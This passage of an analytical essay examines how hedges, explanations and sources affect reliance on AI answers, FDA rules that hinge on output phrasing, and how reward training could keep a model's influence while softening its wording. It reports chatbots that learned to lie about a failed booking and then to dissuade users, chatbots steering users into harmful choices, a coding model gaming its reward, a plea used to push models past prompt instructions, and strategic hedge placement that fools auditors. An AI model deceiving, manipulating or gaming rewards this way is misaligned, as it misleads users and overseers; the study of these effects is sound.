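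| Agreed with the AI | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| When it was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

People agreed more with unhedged answers that were wrong than with those that were correct, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible.

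Explanations increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike, by about 8 points on average. The hedges in Kim, Liao and colleagues' study lowered agreement by 6 to 14 points compared with unhedged answers in the same group. An explanation might therefore cancel much of a hedge's effect, but the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different questions and the one on explanations didn't include hedges. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer, even an uncertain one, which fits this possibility.

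Sources did better, because they increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10 percentage points. But when answers came with both sources and an explanation, people agreed with 77% of the wrong ones, almost as many as when they saw the answer alone. Explanations may have made checking seem less necessary, although people clicked on sources only slightly less often when there was an explanation, and the difference could be due to chance.

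Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, those who did click got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% when people had sources but didn't open them. People chose whether to click, so some of the gap may be because more careful people were likelier to do so. Even after clicking, people usually followed the AI's mistake.

The sources in this experiment were real and relevant, but the ones chatbots provide aren't always. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes research in which citations increased trust even though they did little to support the answer. A developer could therefore offset a hedge's effect by adding links that few users will open.

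Visible mistakes had the opposite effect. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, the AI answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts the share at roughly half. People still agreed with 70% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 83% of wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The researchers didn't plant these contradictions, so the three questions may have differed in other ways. Making explanations more consistent without making answers more accurate would remove one of the few warning signs that readers notice.

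### Subject, friendliness and order

People also read hedges differently depending on the subject. In another of the trivia experiments, Zhou and colleagues found that participants relied on weak phrases such as "It could be" for 12% to 15% of mathematical questions, but only 6% to 7% of questions on philosophy, religion and law. They suggest that people still think of computers as good at calculation. If so, a hedge on a drug dose might reduce reliance less than the same hedge on a diagnosis.

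Friendliness seems to have a much smaller direct effect on reliance than the published abstract of *REL-A.I.* suggests. The abstract states that polite openings such as "I'm happy to help!" lead people to rely 30% more on an AI. In the 2024 version, the 30% is the gap between participants who found the friendly agent more competent and those who found it less competent. That is a correlation, and people who think an agent is competent would probably rely on it more with or without a greeting. The greetings themselves increased reliance by an average of only 1.7%, though they made the agent seem much warmer.

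Warmth could have more influence by changing the content of a model's answers. Isley and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training models to be warmer can make their answers more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. A user may well follow such an answer even if it is heavily hedged, because it confirms what they already thought.

The order of options might also offset a hedge, because a doctor can anchor on the first diagnosis in a list. The list experiments described earlier didn't test this by showing different people the same options in different orders.

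## Rules that depend on how an output is phrased

Under US law, software that helps doctors make decisions about patients can count as a medical device. If it does, the developer may need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. Whether a product counts as a device depends partly on whether it gives the doctor one answer or several.

### Four criteria for an exemption

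Congress exempted some of this software in December 2016, through the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the law's four criteria, all of which a product has to meet:

1. It isn't intended to acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from sensors such as ECG leads.
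2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It is intended to support health professionals, or give them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is intended to let those professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

The guidance isn't legally binding, but in practice the FDA's interpretation determines which products qualify (National Law Review, *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health*, 2026).

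The exemption covers only software for professionals. The FDA treats software that gives patients medical recommendations as a device regardless of wording, although under other policies it chooses not to regulate some of this software. A developer couldn't use the exemption for a product meant for the woman with the swollen calf, whichever of the four answers it gave her. If the product were meant for her doctor instead, the form of the answer could affect whether the exemption applies.

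### Lists qualify and single answers don't

The law's third criterion mentions only supporting professionals and giving them recommendations. The FDA interprets this to mean that the software should offer information and options. It must not provide a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive", or be intended to replace or direct the professional's judgement. Lists of options qualify, even if they are prioritised. For example, software that ranks the treatments for a patient's irregular heartbeat meets the criterion, while software that names a single treatment generally doesn't.

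In a 2019 draft, the FDA had proposed to classify software partly by whether it "drives" or merely "informs" a patient's care. That is closer to a rule based on the software's effect, because it concerns the software's role in the decision. The FDA abandoned this idea in its final guidance of September 2022, according to Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022).

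The FDA's 2022 guidance relied more on the form of the output. The agency wrote that automation bias may be more likely when software gives a single output instead of a list, because the user is more likely to accept a single output without considering other information (quoted from the consultancy Innolitics' copy of the text, *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*). The experiments on lists described earlier don't establish this for clinicians.

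The FDA was not as lenient with hedges or probability scores. In 2022, it said that telling a doctor a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease counted as a specific output, as did giving a risk score or probability for a disease, so both failed the third criterion.

### What changed in 2026

The FDA issued a revised version on January 6, 2026, and reissued it on January 29 with a minor correction. A single recommendation still fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA now intends to use "enforcement discretion", meaning it won't enforce device requirements. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger say it is unclear why the agency didn't broaden its interpretation of the criterion. Either approach gives developers the same result, but the FDA can later withdraw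 its enforcement discretion.

The agency also removed the sentences on "may exhibit signs" and risk scores, and its comparison of single outputs with lists. It moved the rest of its discussion of automation bias to the fourth criterion, where it now concerns urgent decisions.

The FDA gives seven examples of software it would leave alone under the new policy. One predicts the risk of future heart attacks and similar events, another predicts the risk of death or complications in the year after a lung transplant, and a third recommends a specific antibiotic. Gonzalez and Newberger generally welcome looser rules for low-risk software, but they warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses could harm patients if developers haven't validated them properly.

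The table applies both versions of the third criterion to four outputs the software might show the woman's doctor. The FDA hasn't ruled on these outputs, so the entries are interpretations.

| Output | 2022 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| "The patient has a deep vein thrombosis" | Fails | Fails |
| "I'm not sure, but this could be a deep vein thrombosis" | Fails | Probably fails |
| "There is a 60% chance of a deep vein thrombosis" | Fails | Unclear |
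| A ranked list of four diagnoses | Qualifies | Qualifies |

Enforcement discretion probably wouldn't cover the first two outputs, because the doctor still has other plausible diagnoses to consider. The probability is harder to judge, because the FDA's two examples of risk prediction concern future events, while the woman either has a clot now or doesn't.

Hedging a diagnosis still does not seem to help software meet the third criterion. Two of the FDA's examples of regulated software use the same five measurements of the time between heartbeats. One diagnoses atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder, while the other identifies a "possible heart rhythm irregularity" and recommends more tests. The FDA decided that both fail the third criterion, as well as the first two. A developer trying to meet the third criterion would therefore do better to add alternatives than to add the word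 "possibly".

### Artificial options

According to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), policymakers and people in industry complained that the 2022 version made developers add alternatives, or "engineer artificial choice", even when clinical guidelines clearly favoured one option. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) also says that version seemed to require a list of options in every situation.

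Suppose the guidelines recommend one antibiotic for a patient. A developer could satisfy the 2022 version by listing that antibiotic above two drugs that the doctor shouldn't prescribe. The list would reflect the evidence less accurately than the single name, and the doctor might well prescribe the same drug either way.

The National Law Review article reports a related worry from critics including Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA head, that developers would deliberately limit what their products could do to avoid uncertainty about expensive regulation. Neither complaint includes a count of how many products changed, but both suggest that people who know the industry expect developers to adapt their outputs to the rule.

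The 2026 policy addresses the complaint about artificial options, but applying it requires deciding when only one option is appropriate. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) and Covington both note that the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate", and the National Law Review article adds that the agency doesn't explain how it will judge whether an option qualifies.

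The FDA comes closest to a standard for when software may give a single diagnosis in one of its seven examples. The software in that example gives several possible diagnoses, or only one if the alternatives are "highly improbable". The agency sets no threshold for "highly improbable". A torn muscle with a probability of 25% clearly doesn't qualify, so the woman's doctor should get a list. If the software put the probability of a clot at 95%, it would be unclear from the guidance whether it could leave out the other diagnoses.

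This example is less of a phrasing rule than the 2022 version, because the form of the answer should depend on the evidence, as with a conformal prediction set. But it could also reward overconfidence, because a developer that prefers single answers benefits if its model rates every alternative as highly improbable. The FDA recommends that developers describe their validation studies, but it doesn't set a test for whether those ratings are accurate.

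### How much depends on the wording

All seven examples describe the software as leaving the decision to a health care professional (HCP). In three, the output is "for an HCP to consider", and in the other four, a professional reviews it. These phrases describe the software's purpose and needn't appear on the screen, so a developer could adopt them with almost no effort. If they were enough to avoid regulation, the rule would be very weak.

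They aren't enough. The FDA follows the examples with ten variants that it would still regulate, and the agency's Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, identify the criteria that each variant fails. Seven fail because of the data they use, and three because the decision is urgent. Four of the ten show the pattern:

| The FDA would leave alone | The FDA would still regulate | Reason |
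|---|---|---|
| Predicting the risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicting an event in the next 24 hours | Urgency |
| Recommending an antibiotic from symptoms and history | Also analysing spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Data |
| Recommending care for chronic back pain | Recommending care for back pain after an injury | Urgency |
| Summarising a radiologist's findings and suggesting a diagnosis | Also analysing the image | Data |

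Only one of the ten variants has a fault that resembles phrasing. It establishes a "definitive diagnosis", which Faruq and Deoras think directs the professional's judgement. But it also analyses images or signals, so none of the variants fails because of its wording alone.

Software that produces a list can also be regulated. The FDA would regulate software that ranks possible diagnoses from an image, because the software analyses the image. Under the fourth criterion, the FDA also treats two very similar lists differently. It exempts software that searches a database of clinical studies and ranks chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient, but regulates software that does much the same for depression treatments. The chemotherapy software gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient, while the depression software does neither.

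This difference probably matters more than the number of options. The hedges in Kim, Liao and colleagues' study seem to have helped mostly by prompting people to check the answer, and a doctor can do that only if there is something to check it against.

The fourth criterion also comes closest to addressing reliance, since it is meant to keep professionals from relying primarily on the software. But the FDA judges this mainly by what the developer discloses rather than by what professionals do, though it says developers may need usability testing in some cases. A doctor could have access to every study and read none of them, much as most participants in Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment never opened a source.

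*From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (2026) argues that generative language models can't satisfy the fourth criterion. Doctors can't inspect how the model reached its answer, its explanation afterwards may not reflect the real process, and its citations may be invented or may not support the claim. These problems are serious, but the FDA asks for a summary of the general approach, the data and the sources, not a record of the model's computations. A chatbot that links each recommendation to a published guideline might therefore qualify. Covington points out that the FDA doesn't explain how products such as chatbots for clinicians could meet the criteria.

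The form of the answer therefore determines the outcome only when a product has passed the other tests: the data are ordinary medical information, the decision isn't urgent, and the doctor can review the basis for the answer. That is still a large category, which could include a chatbot into which a doctor types a patient's symptoms and test results.

### Wording rules for wearables

A second FDA guidance document, released on January 6, 2026, depends more directly on wording. It covers wellness products such as fitness wristbands. The agency doesn't regulate these products as medical devices if they are low-risk and meet certain conditions.

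Gonzalez and Newberger say that when a reading is outside the range suitable for wellness use, such a product may tell the wearer that seeing a health professional could be helpful, but it can't call the reading abnormal. According to the National Law Review article, it also can't name a disease or recommend a specific clinical action.

The same wristband with the same reading could therefore be a wellness product or a medical device, depending on how its message is worded. A developer also has to validate any readings that resemble clinical ones, such as blood pressure, so wording isn't the only factor here either.

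Gonzalez and Newberger expect the rule to confuse people, since the message tells them to seek medical advice without explaining why. The message could also prompt as many visits to the doctor as the word "abnormal" would, or more if people imagine something worse. Researchers could test this fairly easily by randomly assigning the two messages to wearers with the same reading.

### Telling a language model to follow the rule

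A developer might hope to qualify for the exemption by instructing a chatbot to stay within its limits. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested such instructions on the May 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3 in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*.

The researchers told each model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office and that the FDA hadn't authorised it as a device. The instructions allowed the model to support health professionals or give them recommendations, but prohibited advice that replaced or directed their judgement, such as specific diagnoses or treatments, especially in urgent cases.

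The researchers then made three requests in each of five specialties. They first asked about preventive care, then described an emergency, such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose, and finally tried to get around the instructions with a plea that included the words "I am just an intern and I don't know what to do". They repeated each set five times, which gave 25 answers per model for each type of request.

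| Request | GPT-4 gave device-like advice | Llama-3 gave device-like advice |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Plea from an intern | 80% | 36% |

The zero for Llama-3 counts only its final answers. In four preventive-care answers, the model began to give device-like advice and then replaced the text with an apology. The plea, which was meant to break the rules, worked less often than describing an emergency.

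Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate. But their table lists "Give aspirin" as Llama-3's advice for both anaphylaxis and an opioid overdose. Aspirin treats neither, so either the table or the judgement must be wrong. These results come from a preprint, which a journal published in March 2025 as *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*.

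In the experiment, an instruction in the prompt did not reliably keep these two models within the exemption. Both are now more than two years old, and newer models may follow such instructions more closely. Not every violation is clearly a failure, either. When someone has stopped breathing after an overdose, telling the user to give naloxone, which reverses the effects of opioids, is better than staying within the exemption.

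But the experiment shows little about phrasing. The instructions didn't mention that lists of options qualify, so the models had no reason to turn a diagnosis into a list. The researchers counted specific diagnoses and treatments for an emergency but did not report how often the models hedged them. They also changed only the prompt, and training a model with a reward for staying within the exemption could have a very different effect.

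### What developers ask of their models

AI companies write their own standards for how their models should express uncertainty. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI replaced it with a new version on October 29, 2026, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new version is organised around five values. One of them is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also removed most of the detailed guidance on style from the Spec.

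This standard requires accuracy rather than particular words. A model that wrote "I'm not sure" about an answer it was confident in would violate it. The change may be smaller than it looks, since Mowshowitz (2026) finds in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new version is similar to the old one in practice.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists two more specific entries from the February 2025 version: "Express uncertainty" and an instruction to provide information without giving regulated advice. The distinction between information and advice is much like the FDA's between offering options and directing a decision. A model could follow the second instruction by rewording advice, such as "You should go to hospital", as information, such as "People with these symptoms usually need a scan in hospital". The woman with the swollen calf would probably do the same thing after reading either.

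Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes how Claude behaves. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes its list of honesty traits, which includes being calibrated. This trait also requires accuracy rather than particular words. Anthropic has also written that it doesn't want Claude to hedge everything when it helps.

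A written standard influences a model only as far as training rewards the model for meeting it. Checking a single answer for a phrase is easier than measuring calibration, which takes many answers, and some grading rubrics award points for safety phrases. A company can therefore ask for accurate uncertainty in its published standard and still train its models to produce stock safety phrases.

Even if a model were perfectly calibrated, its developer would have to choose how it expresses uncertainty. If the model estimates a 60% chance of a clot, it can honestly hedge, state the probability or list the alternatives. Only the list clearly meets the FDA's third criterion, so a developer that wants the exemption has a reason to avoid the other two, even when "60%" would be more useful to the doctor.

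## Why a phrasing rule could change the words and leave the influence

A developer who wants a product to qualify under a phrasing rule can make it less influential or just make it sound less directive. Rewording is usually easier, and ordinary language model training could produce the new wording without anyone intending to evade the rule.

### From the rule to the model

Suppose a company sells a diagnostic chatbot to clinics and wants the FDA's exemption. Nobody at the company can read every answer, so its engineers write an automatic check for directive wording, such as "the patient has" or a diagnosis with no alternatives. They can use the check to block failing answers before a doctor sees them. They can also add it to the training reward, the score that training pushes a model to raise.

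In reinforcement learning, the model produces many varied answers, a program scores them, and small adjustments to the model make high-scoring answers more likely. If the score includes the phrasing check, answers that pass become more common. If it also includes doctors' reactions, training favours the passing answers that doctors like or follow most. This can happen without the model having any knowledge of the rule or intention to evade it.

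A filter can have a similar effect without further training. If the software drafts ten answers, discards those that fail the check and shows the one with the highest predicted approval, doctors will see the most appealing answer that the rule allows.

Companies also choose between whole versions of a model. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of its social chatbots and tested new ones on real users for a week at a time. Seven of the eight versions it released after launch increased engagement. If a medical company tested several compliant versions and kept the one doctors followed most, it would be selecting for influence, even if influence played no part in training.

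### A simple model of the reward

The incentive can be written as a sum:

reward = v × influence − penalty for directive wording − cost of offsetting features

Influence is measured in percentage points, as before, and *v* is the increase in reward per point. Offsetting features are anything that restores influence without failing the check, such as a longer explanation or links to sources. They have drawbacks. For example, users may dislike long answers.

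Suppose *v* is 1, a directive answer has an influence of 22 points, and a hedged answer has 15. These numbers are invented, but they are close to what Kim, Liao and colleagues' experiment implies for first-person hedges. Suppose also that offsetting features can restore the missing 7 points at a cost of 3.

| Answer | Influence | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | 22 | 22 − penalty |
| Hedged | 15 | 15 |
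| Hedged, with offsetting features | 22 | 22 − 3 = 19 |

The directive answer earns the most while the penalty is below 3. Above 3, the hedged answer with offsetting features earns the most, however large the penalty gets. An inspector who counted directive answers would see them disappear, but the chatbot's influence would still be 22 points.

If offsetting is impossible, the model has only the first two options. The directive answer then scores higher until the penalty reaches 7, and above that, influence falls to 15. A penalty of 5 would therefore have no effect, whereas with offsetting it would change the wording of every answer without changing anybody's decision.

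If *v* is 0, nothing rewards the model for restoring influence. Even a tiny penalty then produces plain hedged answers with an influence of 15, and the rule works as presumably intended. Between these extremes, offsetting features increase the model's net reward when 7 × *v* is more than 3, or *v* is above about 0.43.

The features could weaken the rule even if they only partly offset the hedge. If they restored only 5 of the 7 points for the same deduction, the hedged answer with features would score 17, still more than the plain hedge, and 91% of the influence would remain.

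The example also assumes that offsetting features add nothing to a directive answer. If they added 7 points to a directive answer too, training would already have used them before the rule existed, and the chatbot's influence would have been 29. A rule with a penalty above 7 would then reduce that influence to 22.

The argument therefore requires that some features of an answer, such as an explanation, increase reliance more when the answer is hedged than when it is blunt. This is plausible, since someone who already accepts a blunt answer has less need of an explanation. But none of the experiments described earlier compared how much an explanation adds to reliance in the two cases.

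### Where training rewards influence

A real model will behave like this only if its training rewards users' acceptance of its answers, either directly or through their approval. Other features of an answer must also be able to offset the hedging, as the experiments on explanations suggest they can, and the check must cover only the wording.

The coding company Cursor provides the clearest case of a direct reward for uptake. Its Tab model suggests the next change to a programmer's code, and the programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

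0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. The reward Cursor actually used was more complicated. After training, the model made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. That works out at about as many accepted suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), assuming both figures are relative changes and the number of opportunities stayed the same.

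This is a fairly benign result. The model was penalized for rejected suggestions, so it learned to withhold them when a programmer was unlikely to accept. But the reward depends on acceptance, not correctness, so it would score a medical chatbot equally whether the diagnosis a doctor accepted was right or wrong.

Cursor's coding assistant, Composer, learned to answer cautiously because of a flaw in its reward. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made to users' code. The model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write.

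Such questions are useful when a request is unclear, but Composer was asking them because the reward favored them, much as in strategic hedging. The developers noticed because they tracked how often it edited code, and they changed the reward. A company that tracked only how cautious its model sounded might have thought the model was improving. But Composer gave up influence when it asked a question instead of editing, so the case doesn't show a model keeping its influence while softening its wording.

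Users' approval is a less reliable reward for influence, because it rewards influence only if people who follow an answer are more likely to approve of it afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes models that were optimised for "love" reactions. Users tend to give that reaction at the end of a conversation, so the models began to say "bye" more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions, and neither habit would affect a diagnosis.

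In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on feedback from simulated users. Some of these users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it tended to enjoy it and rate the chatbot more highly. After training, the chatbot led a much larger share of users into the harmful choice, partly by leaving out the negative consequences. The researchers acknowledge that the setup was unrealistic, but it shows how rewarding a chatbot for users' approval can end up rewarding it for influencing their choices.

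Another of their experiments is the closest to what a phrasing rule might do. A chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users reacted badly to hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned in training to lie and say the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

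That filter screened whole conversations for harm, a broader test than checking for directive wording, yet training still produced harmful behaviour that the filter missed. But filtering did reduce harmful behaviour in some of the other settings, so blocking one tactic doesn't always lead to a subtler one.

A developer can also reduce the reward for offsetting hedges. Meta used trained annotators' preferences as the main reward for its chatbots because signals from ordinary users were noisy. It also predicted whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but used those predictions only to select training examples. Nie and colleagues also filtered comparisons by how much the two responses differed in length, so that the reward wouldn't depend too heavily on length. A medical developer could do the same to keep its model from compensating for hedges with longer explanations.

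In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a small model by rewarding it for shifting another model's stance on a seven-point scale. After three rounds of messages, the average shift was 0.38 points, up from 0.21 before training. The trained model was also more persuasive with two other models it hadn't practised on. Cheng and You report that training can teach a model to include more information and more calibration in order to persuade. If that holds generally, a model might learn to sound measured because doing so is persuasive, even without a phrasing rule. But the audience was made up of language models, and people may react differently.

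None of these developers or researchers penalised directive wording while also rewarding uptake, so their results support parts of the argument but don't test all of it. A company that trained its model only to match expert diagnoses would have a *v* close to zero. A phrasing rule could then reduce the model's influence, unless the company later chose between versions by how often doctors followed their advice.

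### What a hedge tells the reader

A rule that makes hedging more common changes how much each hedge means, and a reader who knows how a chatbot uses hedges can work that out. The effect of a hedge on people can therefore change, although the discussion so far has treated it as fixed.

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, measured how often five open-weight models hedge without being asked to. They gave each model 142 factual questions, both in full and with a key detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the incomplete questions and answered the rest.

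They hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The counts below follow from the study's percentages.

| | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 64.0% |
| Unhedged | 390 | 579 | 40.2% |
| All answers | 518 | 651 | 44.3% |

Some questions were incomplete, and the complete ones included specialist questions and some written to mislead, so the overall error rate isn't a general estimate of how often these models are wrong. Answers to the incomplete questions were wrong 52.0% of the time, and answers to the complete ones were wrong 39.1% of the time. The raters counted "likely" as a milder qualification instead of a hedge, so some of the "unhedged" answers expressed a little doubt.

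Bayes' rule shows where the 64% comes from:

P(wrong | hedged) = (0.443 × 0.247) / (0.443 × 0.247 + 0.557 × 0.111) ≈ 0.64

The hedge is informative because the models used it 2.2 times as often on wrong answers as on right ones. Suppose a rule leads the developer to hedge every answer. The two rates, 0.247 and 0.111, both become 1:

P(wrong | hedged) = (0.443 × 1) / (0.443 × 1 + 0.557 × 1) ≈ 0.44

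About 44% of all answers are wrong, and the reader cannot tell from the wording which ones are more doubtful. Partial compliance also makes hedges less informative. If the developer hedged a random half of the previously unhedged answers, hedged answers would be wrong 47% of the time instead of 64%.

Hedging every answer could even increase reliance. Suppose these had been yes-or-no questions, and a reader who couldn't check anything followed every answer that was more likely right than wrong. Before the rule, this reader would accept the 969 unhedged answers and reject the 200 hedged ones, and would be right 707 times. After the rule, every answer would have a 56% chance of being right as far as the reader could tell, so the reader would accept all 1,169 and be right only 651 times. The reader would also accept 518 wrong answers instead of 390.

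A more demanding reader, who wanted at least a 58% chance that an answer was right, would react in the opposite way, accepting the unhedged answers before the rule and no answers after it. Neither reader could then use the wording to tell better answers from worse ones.

The developer could instead soften every answer by one step. "This is a clot" would become "this is probably a clot", and "I'm not sure, but this could be a clot" would become "I really can't tell, but a clot is one possibility". The answers would still differ in how confident they sounded, so a doctor who had learned the new scale would make the same decisions as before. In Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, people relied slightly more on moderate phrases from an agent that was usually unsure, which suggests that people do adjust in this direction, though far from completely.

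### Why a reward for uptake makes hedges less informative

Economists call a message *cheap talk* when sending it doesn't itself affect the sender's payoff or bind the sender. The classic model is in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, the receiver acts on the sender's message, and their interests partly differ. In equilibrium, when neither can gain by changing strategy alone, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in. The receiver does better on average when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

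Suppose a chatbot knows the chance of a clot, which is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. A doctor responds with a level of urgency equal to the chance the doctor infers. The chatbot's training reward is highest when the doctor acts 10 points more urgently than the true chance warrants. If the doctor believed every percentage the chatbot stated, training would teach the chatbot to add 10 points to each one, and an experienced doctor would learn to subtract them.

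In this example, a stable arrangement has at most two messages, "below 30%" and "above 30%". The doctor responds to each with an urgency at the midpoint of its range, 15 for the first and 65 for the second. When the true chance is exactly 30%, the most rewarded urgency is 40, which is 25 points from either response, so both messages earn the chatbot the same reward. The first message earns more when the true chance is lower, and the second earns more when it is higher. If the most rewarded urgency were 25 points or more above the true chance, no message would carry any information.

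A reward for uptake doesn't depend at all on whether the answer is true. In *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) study senders with this kind of incentive, such as salespeople on commission. They show that every message the sender uses must give the same payoff, since otherwise the sender would always choose the one with the highest payoff. So if readers followed hedged answers less often, a model rewarded only for uptake would stop hedging. A penalty for directive wording would bring hedges back, but because the penalty would be the same for right and wrong answers, the model would have no reason to hedge the wrong ones in particular.

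Some information can still survive. In one of Lipnowski and Ravid's examples, a seller wants to make a sale but doesn't care which product the buyer chooses, so the seller has no reason to lie about which is best and can credibly name it. Similarly, a chatbot rewarded equally for any diagnosis a doctor accepted would have no incentive to misreport which was most likely, though it would have an incentive to exaggerate how likely it was. The order of its list of possible diagnoses might therefore stay informative even if its hedges did not.

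These models assume that the sender chooses each message to suit itself. A developer may have more control, because training largely determines how a chatbot hedges before anyone asks it a question. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses a sender who commits in advance to a way of revealing information and can't distort or conceal the result.

Their example is a prosecutor who wants convictions. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. With no evidence, the judge convicts nobody, and with perfect evidence, 30 people. But the prosecutor can design an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Anyone it incriminates is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60, even though the judge knows how the investigation works.

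A developer could place hedges in the same way. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers to difficult questions, of which 30 are right, and doctors follow any answer that is at least 50% likely to be right. If the developer hedges 40 of the wrong answers and none of the others, doctors will follow the 60 unhedged answers, half of which are wrong. An auditor would find that every hedged answer was wrong and might well conclude that the system was honest about its uncertainty.

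Real developers can't sort right answers from wrong ones this precisely, and real doctors don't know the hedging policy. The example still shows that a hedge can be truthful and informative while the overall pattern of hedging serves the developer's interests.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) sets out a benchmark that tests whether a model stays honest when it advises someone under a payoff that rewards vagueness. The researchers tell an existing model about the payoff instead of training it on one. The benchmark can therefore test how a model behaves when it knows about an incentive, but not what it would learn from being rewarded for vagueness.

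### If hedges work whatever their motive

A phrasing rule could still reduce influence if hedges make people more cautious regardless of why they are there. Even the randomly placed hedges in Kim, Liao and colleagues' experiment lowered agreement. In the reward model, influence stays at 22 points only if the offsetting features restore all the loss. If they restored half, the rule would still remove 3.5 points, and a regulator could achieve this without measuring anyone's decisions.

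The theory also assumes unusually careful readers. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites experiments in which people trusted biased messages too much even though they knew the sender's incentives. A credulous reader would keep treating a hedge as a sign of doubt after it had stopped being one. In the example based on Sadi and colleagues' figures, this reader would think a hedged answer was 64% likely to be wrong when the true figure was 44%, and would rely on the AI less than its accuracy justified. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that receivers sometimes make the opposite mistake and discount information too strongly. Someone who dismissed every hedge as legal boilerplate would miss the warning even when a chatbot hedged honestly.

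This reply is probably right for many users, at least at first. Most people in Li and Steyvers' experiment needed dozens of rounds with instant feedback to correct for a skewed confidence score. A doctor may wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and the woman with the swollen calf may use the chatbot only once. Hedges could keep much of their effect on people like her long after regular users have learned to ignore them.

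But a hedge that lowers an answer's influence whatever its motive also lowers the influence of right answers. Kim, Liao and colleagues' results suggested that hedging every answer from an accurate AI could cause more wrong decisions than it prevents. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the hedge lowers influence equally on right and wrong answers, the rule does more good than harm only if following a wrong answer is more than nine times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That might be true when the AI recommends a dangerous operation, but it is unlikely when the AI correctly suspects a blood clot and the hedge persuades the woman to stay at home.

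## What training has been seen to do to hedging

There may be no published experiment that directly tests the argument about phrasing rules. In such a test, researchers would train one copy of a chatbot to be useful and another to be useful while avoiding directive wording, then measure how often people followed each one's answers. The closest studies either trained a model and let other AI models judge its answers, or measured people's reactions without training anything. They are indirect evidence, because they show how common rewards change a model's wording but not how that changes its influence on people.

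### Raters and AI judges that mark down hedges

The best-known evidence that training discourages hedging comes from *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024). It compared models from 2023 before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to write answers that human raters would prefer. When asked to say how sure they were, the models used more expressions of doubt than of certainty before this stage, and the reverse after it.

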